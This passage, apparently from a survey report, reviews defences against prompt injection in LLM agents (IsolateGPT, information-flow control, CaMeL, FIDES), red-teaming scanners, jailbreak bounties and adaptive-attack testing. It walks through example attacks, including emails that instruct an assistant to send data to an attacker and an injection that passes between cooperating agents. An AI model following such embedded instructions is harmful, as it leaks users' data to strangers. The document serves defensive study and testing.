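*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), first called SecGPT, isolates a chatbot's apps from one another. Chatbots had begun to support apps from outside developers, and these apps all shared one model and one memory. A ride-hailing app could therefore tell the model to inflate a competitor's fares whenever the user compared prices. In IsolateGPT, each app has its own instance of the model, and a central hub passes requests between apps with the user's permission. The system handled a set of standard requests as well as a version without isolation did, and the performance overhead was under 30% for about three-quarters of them. But isolation doesn't protect an app from the material it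 reads. A malicious email still reaches the model inside the email app, which may have permission to send mail.

Information-flow control, an older idea in computer security, tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts where it can go. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, applied it to agents in September 2024. In an ordinary agent, the model $\mathcal{M}$ chooses step $s_i$ from the user's request $q$, the earlier steps and their outputs $o$:

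$$s_i \leftarrow \mathcal{M}(q,\ s_1,\dots,s_{i-1},\ o_1,\dots,o_{i-1})$$

One malicious email among the outputs a planner reads can change every later step. In one design, a security monitor removes any output that depends, directly or indirectly, on an untrusted source before the planner chooses the next step. The planner can therefore react to trusted results as it goes, while a separate executor works with the full data.

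In one of their examples, a user asks the assistant to read emails about budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. An attacker has sent an email with "Budgets" in the subject line, and its text tells the assistant to send all the budgets to the attacker. An ordinary agent may add that step to its plan, but the monitor prevents the planner from seeing the email. Wu and colleagues proved that untrusted data cannot influence the plan in their design, whichever model the design uses, and it stopped every attack they tried. The proof assumes that the labels are correct, and it covers the plan but not the data that the plan processes.

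### CaMeL and the email assistant

Untrusted data can do harm even if the plan is sound. Suppose the user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. In the two-model design, the quarantined model looks for the address, and an instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model, which never reads the notes, then sends the document to that address.

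CaMeL, which Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in March 2025, was designed to close this gap. Willison explains that the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python, and an interpreter runs the program and tracks how each value was derived. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, a policy (a short function written by a developer) checks these tags and allows or denies the call.

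For example, a user might tell an email assistant built this way: "Summarise this morning's emails about the Harlow order and send the summary to the colleague who is taking it over. The address is in the emails." The planner sees this request and a description of the tools, and writes a program like this:

```
emails  = search_mail("Harlow order", date="today")
address = ask_reader("Find the colleague's address", emails, EmailAddress)
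summary = ask_reader("Summarise these emails", emails, Text)
send_mail(to=address, body=summary)
```

The interpreter then carries it out:

1. It runs the search and tags each email with its sender as the source and the company's staff as the permitted readers. One of the emails is from a stranger who put "Harlow order" in the subject line.
2. It gives the emails to the second model, which has no tools. The model returns an address, and the interpreter checks that it has the form of an email address.
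3. It asks the second model for the summary. Both the address and the summary inherit the tags of all the emails, including the stranger's.
4. Before sending, it runs the policy for outgoing mail. The policy looks up the address in the company directory, because the address came from an email and not from the user. If the address belongs to someone on the staff, who may read the summary, the message goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user or blocks the message.

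If the stranger's email asks for the sales figures, the second model may be fooled, but it cannot open or send anything. The program contains no line that fetches the figures, and nothing in the email can add one. If the email tricks the second model into returning the stranger's address, that address fails the directory check. The check wouldn't catch a switch to the wrong colleague's address, and it would also interrupt the user if the person taking over were an outside contractor.

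The design does not prevent false summaries. The stranger's email could make the second model write that the customer has cancelled the order. The program would still run as planned and send the message to the right colleague, who would then act on false information. Costa and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an email makes the model write an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the text of the message to come from trusted sources too, but then the assistant could never send a summary of outside mail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that a manipulated message could carry a further injection to the colleague's own assistant.

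Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found another gap when one agent delegates work to another. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without further policies, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague on Slack. The main agent got the details from a database agent and put the summary into its instructions to a notification agent. The summary still contained an injection from the database. The notification agent treated everything in its instructions as a trusted request, so it also emailed the details to an outside address.

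The proposed remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark of multi-agent systems, injections succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with separate channels. The last two figures are close, but the attack on the three agents shows that someone who knows the design can exploit the gap left by running CaMeL on each agent.

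### Decisions that depend on the email

Requests like the one about budgets are difficult for a planner that cannot read the emails, because the right action depends on their contents. CaMeL's planner can write both possibilities into its program in advance. The emails may then determine which branch runs, but they cannot add a new one.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that labels data by whether it is trusted and whether it is secret. Suppose a user wants the assistant to create a calendar event if any of three emails asks for a meeting. The second model reads the emails and answers yes or no, and the planner receives only that answer. An attacker can make the answer wrong, but one bit is too little to carry an instruction. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date and participants, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading their contents.

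With its policies on, FIDES allowed no successful injections on AgentDojo by the researchers' own count. They excluded attacks that the policies permitted and attacks that only changed some text without diverting the agent, so users may still have received wrong answers.

In the same experiments, adding policies to an ordinary agent cut the share of banking tasks it completed from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%, because the agent lost permission for serious actions as soon as it read anything untrusted. FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the planner's input, so the planner retains more of its permissions. With the same policies, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent on GPT-4o and 16% more on o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

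### Six designs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can be reliably safe. They instead propose six designs for useful agents that developers can build now. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

| Design | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Handles only requests the developer foresaw |
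| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | An injection can still change the text of an email in the plan |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document can get itself misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads outside data, and the planner refers to the results by name | The results can be false or malicious |
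| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program that calls the tools and the second model | The program can still process manipulated data |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Helps only against injections in that message |

Map-reduce suits a request to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model read all the files, an instruction in one of them could make it send out other files. Map-reduce instead has a separate model read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice, so the worst outcome is that a malicious file gets sent to the accounts department.

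CaMeL is an example of the fifth design. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that fixing an email assistant's plan in advance would have little downside, because the assistant's choice of actions should rarely depend on what strangers write.

### What CaMeL costs in practice

In its headline result, CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks, a figure that *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) also cites. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reprints CaMeL's own results by type of task. Three 2026 papers tested CaMeL independently. *SecureClaw* used an adapted version of the released code, while *Kairos* and *The LLMbda Calculus* ran CaMeL with its policies switched on.

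| Results | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's own, with o4-mini | 1 of 963 | 62.5% to 81.4%, by type of task |
| CaMeL's own, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 963 | 1.4% to 53.8%, by type of task |
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |
| *Kairos* | 0.4% (28.3% without a defence) | 40.4% (87.0% without a defence) |
| *The LLMbda Calculus* | Not compared here | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |

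The security results agree closely, but the completion rates vary widely, partly because CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program without seeing the data. It completed 74.3% of travel tasks with o4-mini and 1.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Failures of this kind should become less common as models improve, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their own design reduced performance least for the strongest models.

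The policies will block some tasks even if models improve. *The LLMbda Calculus* quotes the developers of a similar system, who found that many benchmark tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". For example, a user may ask an assistant to do whatever a web page says, which requires it to obey untrusted text. *The LLMbda Calculus* proposes controlled exceptions, in which a developer declares that a program may use a particular untrusted value. With these exceptions, its own system completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL but became measurably less secure.

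### The debate over guarantees

Supporters of these designs want protection that does not depend on how a model responds to text. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first defence he had seen presented as offering strong guarantees, and liked that it didn't rely on more AI, which would still fail some of the time. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao point out that a limit outside the model also still works when the model is replaced, whereas developers have to repeat safety training for each new model.

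Their critics mostly accept this but doubt that agents can do enough useful work within the limits. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that fixed plans break when something unexpected happens, such as a missing software component. A coding agent fixing a bug cannot know in advance which files it will need to open. They say only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policies, so the benchmark makes fixed plans look more practical than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that change as they run, found that every defence it tested on GPT-4o sharply reduced the number of tasks completed.

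Xiang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, propose letting agents revise their plans, with an LLM judging whether each change is safe. The judge would see only a structured description of the change, never the web page or email that led to it, so an attacker would have little room to mislead it. The judge's decision would still lack a strict guarantee. That seems a reasonable compromise for a coding agent, but an email assistant's plans rarely need to change, so the stricter design would limit it much less.

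Someone also has to write the policies. Willison worried about leaving this to users, because he has trouble with such rules himself after two decades of work on application security. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, expect large organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicate and inconsistent policies. They suggest sorting actions by risk. Reading a calendar would need only a basic check, moving a file would need a quick confirmation if untrusted data were involved, and sending an email would need full checks and approval. Users would then see fewer approval requests and might read a larger share of them.

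Tallam and Miller also describe leaks that tags do not catch. If a program uses a secret number to decide how many times to repeat a harmless web request, anyone who can read the website's log can count the requests and learn the number, even though the program never sent it. They propose limiting such loops or combining the requests into one.

The second model adds delay and expense. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer, which made the agent use 1.88 times as many tokens. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sent the whole history back to the planner at every step. Fake cookie banners on web pages remained a problem because the checks could not reliably distinguish them from real ones.

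CaMeL can waste work too, because it checks a tool's policy only when the program reaches that tool. An agent might spend an hour investigating a security alert and then find that it lacks the approval to disconnect the affected machine. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program for possible policy violations before it runs. If the program could break a rule, their tool shows the planner how, and the planner tries to correct the program.

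### What developers can use in 2026

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced the release of FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Developers can now add trust and secrecy labels to their agents without building the labelling system themselves. The toolkit carries the labels with the data as it passes from one tool to the next.

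The release shows that information-flow control has moved beyond research prototypes, but it doesn't show how many developers use it. According to Microsoft, most agents in use still rely on a warning in the system prompt or a hand-made list of permitted actions.

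## What did companies ship, and how were flaws reported?

In 2024 the designs that offer security guarantees were still research prototypes, so companies releasing assistants had to use tools they could download or buy. Free scanners tested models with thousands of known attacks, and cloud providers and start-ups sold filters for models' inputs and outputs. AI companies also started paying outsiders to report some jailbreaks, though they disagreed about whether a jailbreak is a security flaw.

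### How a scanner works

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. At the start of 2024, red teaming of LLMs was mostly manual. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes testers who picked up techniques on Twitter and Discord and had to adapt code from academic papers. The scanner it presents, garak (Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit), first appeared in June 2023 and is now an NVIDIA project. It works like Nmap, which finds the machines and services on a network by sending packets and analysing the replies.

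A garak scan of the email assistant would use four kinds of component:

1. A generator wraps the target. It is a piece of code that passes a prompt to the assistant and returns the reply, so garak can scan a bare model or a complete chatbot in the same way.
2. A probe sends prompts designed to bring out one kind of weakness, sometimes thousands of them in a run. One probe tests whether the target complies with a hidden request to send the conversation to an outside server.
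3. A buff can alter the prompts first, for example by paraphrasing them.
4. A detector reads each reply and judges whether the attack succeeded.

At the end of a run, garak writes a summary page, a file of the successful attacks, and a log of every prompt, reply and verdict. Users can group the summary by one of several lists of risks, and the choice affects which problems appear at the top.

Garak's simplest detectors look for particular words, such as the phrases a model tends to write once a well-known jailbreak has worked. Another detector checks the names of software packages that a model recommends against the public package index, because LLMs that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register such a name and put malware there. Garak uses trained classifiers to detect toxic language.

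Fixed prompts become less useful as developers train models to resist them, so garak also includes an attacking model that chooses each prompt based on the target's last reply. Derczynski and colleagues made it by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small, old model, on conversations in which people had provoked failures. All seven models they report on gave it toxic replies, from 1.0% of replies for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT, an open model. They held at most twenty conversations with each model, so the difference between GPT-3.5's 1.0% and GPT-4's 2.9% could be due to chance. They could not get full results for Cohere's models because the company's service rejected the attacker's prompts as too toxic.

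### PyRIT

Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, on 22 February 2024. Microsoft's red team had started it two years earlier as a set of scripts. PyRIT has five parts: targets, datasets of prompts, attack strategies, a scoring engine and a memory of past exchanges. Its targets and scoring engine correspond to garak's generators and detectors. The main difference is that garak comes with many ready-made attacks, while in PyRIT the tester supplies the goal and some starting prompts, from which an LLM generates more. In its multi-turn mode, PyRIT scores each answer and bases the next prompt on the score, until it reaches the goal.

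Microsoft said that in one exercise on a Copilot product its team generated several thousand malicious prompts and evaluated the answers in hours instead of weeks. It did not say how many flaws the exercise found or how many a manual test would have missed. It also said that PyRIT, its automated testing tool, shows people where to look but does not replace manual testing, which often finds the blind spots. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), also from Microsoft, gives a stronger reason to automate. Because a model's answers vary, a tester has to repeat each prompt many times to estimate how likely a failure is. By November 2025 Microsoft (2025) had built PyRIT into a testing service on Foundry, its platform for AI developers.

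### How often the automatic judges err

A scan produces far too many replies for people to read, so its results depend on the automatic judge. In October 2024 Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, published what they believed was the first hands-on comparison of these tools. The researchers, who work at Fujitsu, ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard (from a company of the same name) and Meta's CyberSecEval on four models, with about 5,000 prompts in all. These are the attack success rates that the scanners reported for jailbreaks:

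| Scanner | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

GPT-4o's rate is 8% on one scanner and 55% on another. Both could be right, because each scanner sends its own prompts, but a customer who sees only one figure learns little about the model. The rankings are a bit more consistent. Llama 3 did best on three of the four scanners, and Command R did worst on three but second best on PyRIT.

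Brokman and colleagues then labelled 1,045 attacks and responses by hand and compared their labels with the scanners' verdicts. The least accurate judge, in garak, was wrong about 26% of the time overall and 37% of the time on successful attacks. If 30 of 200 malicious emails made the assistant leak data, a judge that missed 37% of those leaks would count about 19, giving an attack success rate of 9.5% instead of 15%.

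The mistakes included both passing harmful replies and failing acceptable ones. One rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a reply stating that the model was willing to produce unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon. The errors made by LLM judges were less mechanical. One judge identified harmful information in a reply but passed it because the reply also contained a refusal. In another case, an LLM invented a requirement that the assistant offer users a way to report problems, and the judge then marked a good refusal as a failure.

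The researchers concluded from this comparison that LLM-based judges were the most reliable, with PyRIT's ranked first. That ranking is doubtful because several of the published error rates are far below 1%, and a sample of 1,045 cases split among so many combinations could not produce rates that low. The rates may be fractions printed as percentages. The researchers also excluded all responses with ambiguous outcomes, so the judges probably make more mistakes in ordinary use than the study found.

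Fujitsu's team returned to the problem in March 2026. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write the attack success rate as

$$\text{ASR}(\mathcal{E}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{E}\bigl(x_i, M(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $x_i$ is one of $N$ attack prompts, $M(x_i)$ is the model's reply, and the judge $\mathcal{E}$ returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The score therefore depends on the judge as well as the model. To measure how much, they gave the same replies to garak's default judges, most of which follow fixed rules, and to an LLM, Grok-4.1. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them.

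A second LLM, GPT-5.2, served as referee. The default judges agreed with it 72% of the time, and Grok agreed with it 89% of the time. On requests for malware, the default judge agreed with the referee only 20.7% of the time. Erez and colleagues estimate that the choice of judge can move a reported score by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. The referee matched 93% of 200 labels that the first author assigned by hand, so it could also be wrong. Replacing every default judge with Grok added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $14. The best results came from replacing only 17 of the judges, because fixed rules worked better for a few kinds of attack.

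### What a clean scan does not prove

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 attacks on the email assistant and the scanner reports no successes. If the attempts were independent and the judge perfect, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If the judge also missed 37% of successes, that limit would be nearly 0.5%.

These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the scan. Derczynski and colleagues say that garak cannot give a comprehensive answer about a model's security, because nobody can list all the ways a model might fail. Its probes were all in English at launch. It also doesn't test for problems in the wider system, such as code execution or weak access controls, which caused much of the damage in the product cases of 2024. A scan of Slack AI's model could have found no flaws even though the application searched channels the user had never joined.

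Derczynski and colleagues also object to using the results as a benchmark. Users choose different probes, and a reply that is a failure in one product may be harmless in another. They argue that if the developer has no policy on what the model may say, the model cannot violate one. They intended garak to help people explore a system before deciding what to protect. Brokman and colleagues wanted regulators to set standards for the scanners, so that a tool could not claim to detect a kind of attack if its judge fell below a set accuracy for that kind.

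### Filters for sale

Scanners mostly run before release, while runtime products check traffic once an application is in use. Most runtime products sold in 2024 filtered inputs and outputs. Microsoft announced Prompt Shields in March, and in April Amazon made its guardrails generally available on Bedrock, its service for hosted models. These suited customers who already rented models from the same company. Start-ups such as Lakera and Robust Intelligence offered filters that did not tie the customer to one model provider. Lakera also ran Gandalf, a public game in which players try to get a model to reveal a password, and Microsoft used the game in its demonstrations of PyRIT.

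Buyers had little independent evidence of how well these products worked. The comparison by Xu and colleagues, in which most defences did badly, included only one hosted service, OpenAI's moderation filter. A vendor's own figures usually come from attacks the vendor selected. Customers can't easily check these figures against experience, because they see the requests a filter blocks but not the attacks it misses.

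A customer can test a filter by running a scanner with it on and then off. garak supports this for NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's free toolkit for adding such filters. The scanner's automatic judge can also distort this comparison. If the filter replaces a dangerous answer with a standard notice, a rule that searches for familiar refusal phrases may miss the notice and count the blocked attack as a success.

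Large security companies soon bought many of the start-ups. Cisco announced in August 2024 that it would buy Robust Intelligence. In 2025 Check Point bought Lakera, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, F5 bought CalypsoAI, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, which ran the huntr bounty site. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, the maker of another open-source scanner.

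These acquisitions are good evidence of demand for AI security. The acquirers evidently expected their customers to ask for it and preferred buying a product to spending a year or two building one. But the acquisitions don't show that the products stop attacks. An acquirer also pays for staff, customers and a place in a growing market, which have value even if a determined attacker can get past the product. A customer may also buy the product because an auditor or insurer wants to see one.

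Three of the four security scanners that Fujitsu compared came from NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta, which all publish or sell their own models. The scanners' code is public, so outsiders can check it, but these companies still decide which attacks are in the standard set.

### Paying for jailbreaks

Software companies have long paid outsiders who report flaws, partly to discourage them from exploiting what they find. Anthropic announced a bounty for jailbreaks on 8 August 2024. According to its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the company already rewarded such findings in an invitation-only programme. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) therefore slightly overstated how new the idea was when it reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs.

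The new programme was also invitation-only and covered safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released. It offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in fields such as weapons and cybersecurity, and led to the two-month test of Anthropic's prototype classifiers.

By March 2026 the maximum reward had risen to $35,000 and the scope had narrowed. The rules in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) cover only jailbreaks that get detailed answers to a list of questions about biological threats. Anthropic gives participants free access to a model with the same classifiers as its latest product, and sets the reward for each report at its discretion. The higher maximum may mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, or just that Anthropic values them more.

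Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say they took part, but they need Anthropic's consent to publish a jailbreak, even one it has fixed. This secrecy is easy to defend when the subject is biological weapons, but it means other developers cannot learn from the reports, and outsiders cannot check how many jailbreaks people found or how quickly Anthropic responded.

Google took nearly the opposite approach. Its AI Vulnerability Reward Program, launched in October 2025, excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and problems with a model's values, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google still wants to hear about these problems but does not think a reward programme is the right way to handle them. It does pay for some of their consequences. A "rogue action" in a major product such as Gmail can earn up to $20,000, or $30,000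 with bonuses, according to McDade (2025) in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. In practice, a researcher who gets Gemini to obey a sentence in an email must show how that could harm a user. By the launch, Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says that its Chrome bounty now covers AI features too.

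OpenAI has two public programmes that pay for reports of flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that the first paid rewards for 409 ordinary security flaws between April 2023 and March 2026. The second opened on 26 March 2026 and pays for safety problems that don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. It covers attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks an agent or extracts a user's data, but excludes jailbreaks. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI raised the top payment in its bug bounty to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings.

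| Company | What it pays for | Jailbreaks | Highest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (March 2026) | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | The subject of the programme | $35,000 |
| Google (October 2025) | Harmful actions and other security or abuse flaws in AI products | Excluded | $30,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI (2026) | Security flaws, hijacked agents, abuse of accounts | Excluded, except in private campaigns | $172,000 |

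Organizations other than the model's maker also pay people who find flaws. huntr pays for flaws in open-source AI software, and Mozilla's 0DIN, launched in June 2024, buys jailbreaks and prompt injections that work on other companies' models. Gray Swan, which helped develop circuit breakers, runs public contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the latest offers $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies.

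### Are jailbreaks security bugs?

Companies that exclude jailbreaks from their bounties do so because a bounty normally pays for something the company can fix, and most jailbreaks are new examples of a weakness it already knows about. Without exclusions, a company could also receive thousands of reports of trivial jailbreaks. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* explains that a report to OpenAI's safety programme must include clear steps for solving the problem. OpenAI will not pay for a jailbreak that only produces rude language or information that anyone can find with a search engine. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* likewise exclude harmful uses of an AI product that are already possible with other tools.

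Those reasons don't apply to a method that reliably gets detailed help with a biological weapon. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it runs private bounty campaigns on biological risks in its agent and in GPT-5. The two companies therefore differ less than their public rules suggest, because both pay for the most dangerous jailbreaks through programmes that researchers must apply to join.

The rules on prompt injection have changed more since 2024. That year, OpenAI closed Rehberger's first report on ChatGPT's memory, classing it as a safety issue rather than a security one. A similar report can now go to OpenAI's safety programme, and staff can move reports between that programme and the security one.

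Two of the new conditions still exclude serious findings. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) notes that a hijacking must work at least half of the time. This spares OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but an attacker who can keep trying can succeed with a much lower rate. Reports must also include a fix, which disadvantages anyone who finds a new form of prompt injection, since prompt injection has no known reliable fix. Google's programmes have a similar gap, because they don't reward known issues, such as data theft through prompt injection in Antigravity.

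### Shared records

A bounty report goes to one company, but several bodies tried to give the whole field a common vocabulary and a way to share findings. In January 2024 NIST published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which it revised in March 2025. The 2024 edition sorts attacks by when they happen in a model's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Derczynski and colleagues considered the taxonomy useful for analysing risks but not much help in testing a particular LLM.

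Besides the CVE list, MITRE publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. In October 2024, MITRE started a scheme for companies to share anonymised accounts of AI incidents with one another. Anonymity makes it easier for companies to admit to incidents, but outsiders have more difficulty verifying the accounts.

The Coalition for Secure AI began in July 2024 under OASIS, a standards body. Its founders included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic. It set out to write guidance on securing the AI software supply chain, preparing security teams for AI and managing the risks. The guidance is voluntary, and its publication is not evidence that anyone has become safer.

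The AI Vulnerability Database, a non-profit archive, comes closer to a CVE list for model behaviour. garak can upload its findings there automatically, but the default judges are right only 72% of the time. Automatic uploads will therefore include attacks that never worked, so someone should check the results before sending them.

By early 2025, the CVE programme had not decided how to treat AI flaws, and flaws in hosted assistants may never get a CVE number. Someone who finds a prompt injection can therefore receive a bounty without there being any public record for makers of similar products to learn from.

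## Did the defences hold up under hard testing?

The developers of most 2024 defences reported low attack success rates, usually measured with existing attacks. The rates were often much higher when other people attacked the same defences knowing how they worked. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past twelve published defences, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. Even so, the leading models have become harder to break since 2024.

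### Why old attacks make a defence look strong

Suppose the developer of an email assistant collects 200 malicious emails published by others and adjusts a filter until it blocks 198 of them. The measured attack success rate is then 1%. A real attacker can go beyond those 200 emails by sending one, seeing what happens and changing it, while the filter stays the same.

The two situations measure different quantities. If $s(a, D)$ is the probability that attack $a$ succeeds against defence $D$, then

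$$\text{fixed test} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} s(a, D), \qquad \text{adaptive test} = \max_{a \in B(D)} s(a, D).$$

The fixed test averages over a set $A$ of attacks that existed before the defence, so the developer could tune the defence to them. The adaptive test uses the best attack from $B(D)$, the set of attacks that someone can find within their budget after studying the defence.

Even without new attacks, an attacker who can choose among known jailbreaks can do much better than the average jailbreak does. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 known jailbreaks on GPT-4o and scored the answers from 0 (no use to an attacker) to 1 (fully useful). Only six of the jailbreaks averaged more than 0.3, and the best averaged 0.74. An attacker who could pick the most effective jailbreak for each request would have averaged 0.95.

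By 2020, researchers who study image classifiers already expected any new defence to be tested against adaptive attacks. Fixed tests are still useful because they are easy to run, anyone can repeat them, and many real attackers just copy what they find online. The result of an adaptive test depends on the tester's skill, so a defence may survive one only because the tester was unskilled.

### What a fair test has to state

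In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 272 studies and ran their own comparison of 20 jailbreaks and nine defences on 11 models. They argue that an attack success rate applies only to a particular combination of model, attack, defence, set of harmful requests and judge. Two rates are directly comparable only if all of these match, including their settings.

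Testers first have to specify the attacker's access and knowledge of the defence. They also have to set the attacker's budget, which covers attempts, time, computing power and any other models that help with the attack. When Hong and colleagues changed only the helper model in one automated attack, the attack's success rate against the same target rose from 27% to 61%.

How the answers are judged matters just as much. The same researchers had one automatic judge mark the same saved answers twice, first given the attacker's original goal and then given the attacker's disguised request. The share of answers marked harmful differed by 71 to 87 percentage points.

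Finally, a test has to measure lost usefulness, because a model that refuses everything is perfectly secure. On six hosted models, which answered 89.2% of harmless multiple-choice questions correctly without a defence, Hong and colleagues found:

| Defence | Attack success | Change in correct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | – |
| Phrase filter on the output | 2.7% | −60.6 |
| Reconstructing the request from the answer | 4.6% | −78.5 |
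| Word filter on the input | 9.9% | −69.0 |
| Checking altered copies of the request | 16.5% | −18.2 |
| Combining answers to randomly altered requests | 22.8% | −2.8 |

The two filters are deliberately crude word-matching programs, so these figures are weak evidence about trained guard models. But the figures do show why an attack success rate of 2.7% means little by itself.

One of the nine defences, which adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt, raised attack success on five open models from 37.9% to 41.2% by the main judge's scores. A second judge's scores showed no clear effect.

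Attacks can also fail because a model isn't capable enough to understand them. Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain harmful requests but only 24.8% after jailbreaks rewrote them. It often couldn't understand the rewritten version. A more capable model with the same safety training might have understood it and complied.

### Test beds for jailbreaks

Researchers mostly built their own tests until 2024, when several teams released shared ones. *HarmBench* (2024) was designed to be broad, produce comparable results and use reliable measures. It launched with results for 18 attack methods on 33 models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), its harmful requests cover areas such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical and biological harm. The benchmark includes a judge model trained to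 imitate human decisions, which agrees with people about as often as GPT-4 does.

*JailbreakBench* (2024) accepts any attack, including adaptive ones, and any defence, and scores them all with the same measures. It also keeps an archive of the jailbreaks behind each result and a public leaderboard, so other researchers can check claims.

Souly and colleagues built the StrongREJECT benchmark because they suspected that published jailbreak success rates were too high. Another team had claimed 43% success against GPT-4 with a jailbreak that exploits weak safety training in a rarely used language. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Many older scoring methods counted an answer as a success if the model had not explicitly refused, even if the answer contained nothing useful.

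StrongREJECT has 313 harmful requests with answers that people can check, and an LLM that scores each response:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates the response's specificity and persuasiveness from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescale both ratings to between 0 and 1. A response rated 4 for specificity and 2 for persuasiveness becomes 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a score of 0.5. A reply that doesn't refuse but has no content scores 0, the same as a refusal.

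To check the judges, the team paid five people to label responses from four models, using up a budget of $2,500 on 1,361 responses, and took the median label for each. On the scale from 0 to 1, these were the results:

| Judge | Average overestimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 |
| LLM asked whether the model refused | +0.354 | 0.407 |
| GPT-4 rating how harmful the answer is | +0.208 | 0.262 |
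| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 |
| HarmBench's trained judge | +0.013 | 0.090 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.077 |

Searching for refusal phrases also ranked jailbreaks badly. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rank jailbreaks higher when people found them less effective. HarmBench's judge and StrongREJECT both had correlations above 0.8 with the human ranking.

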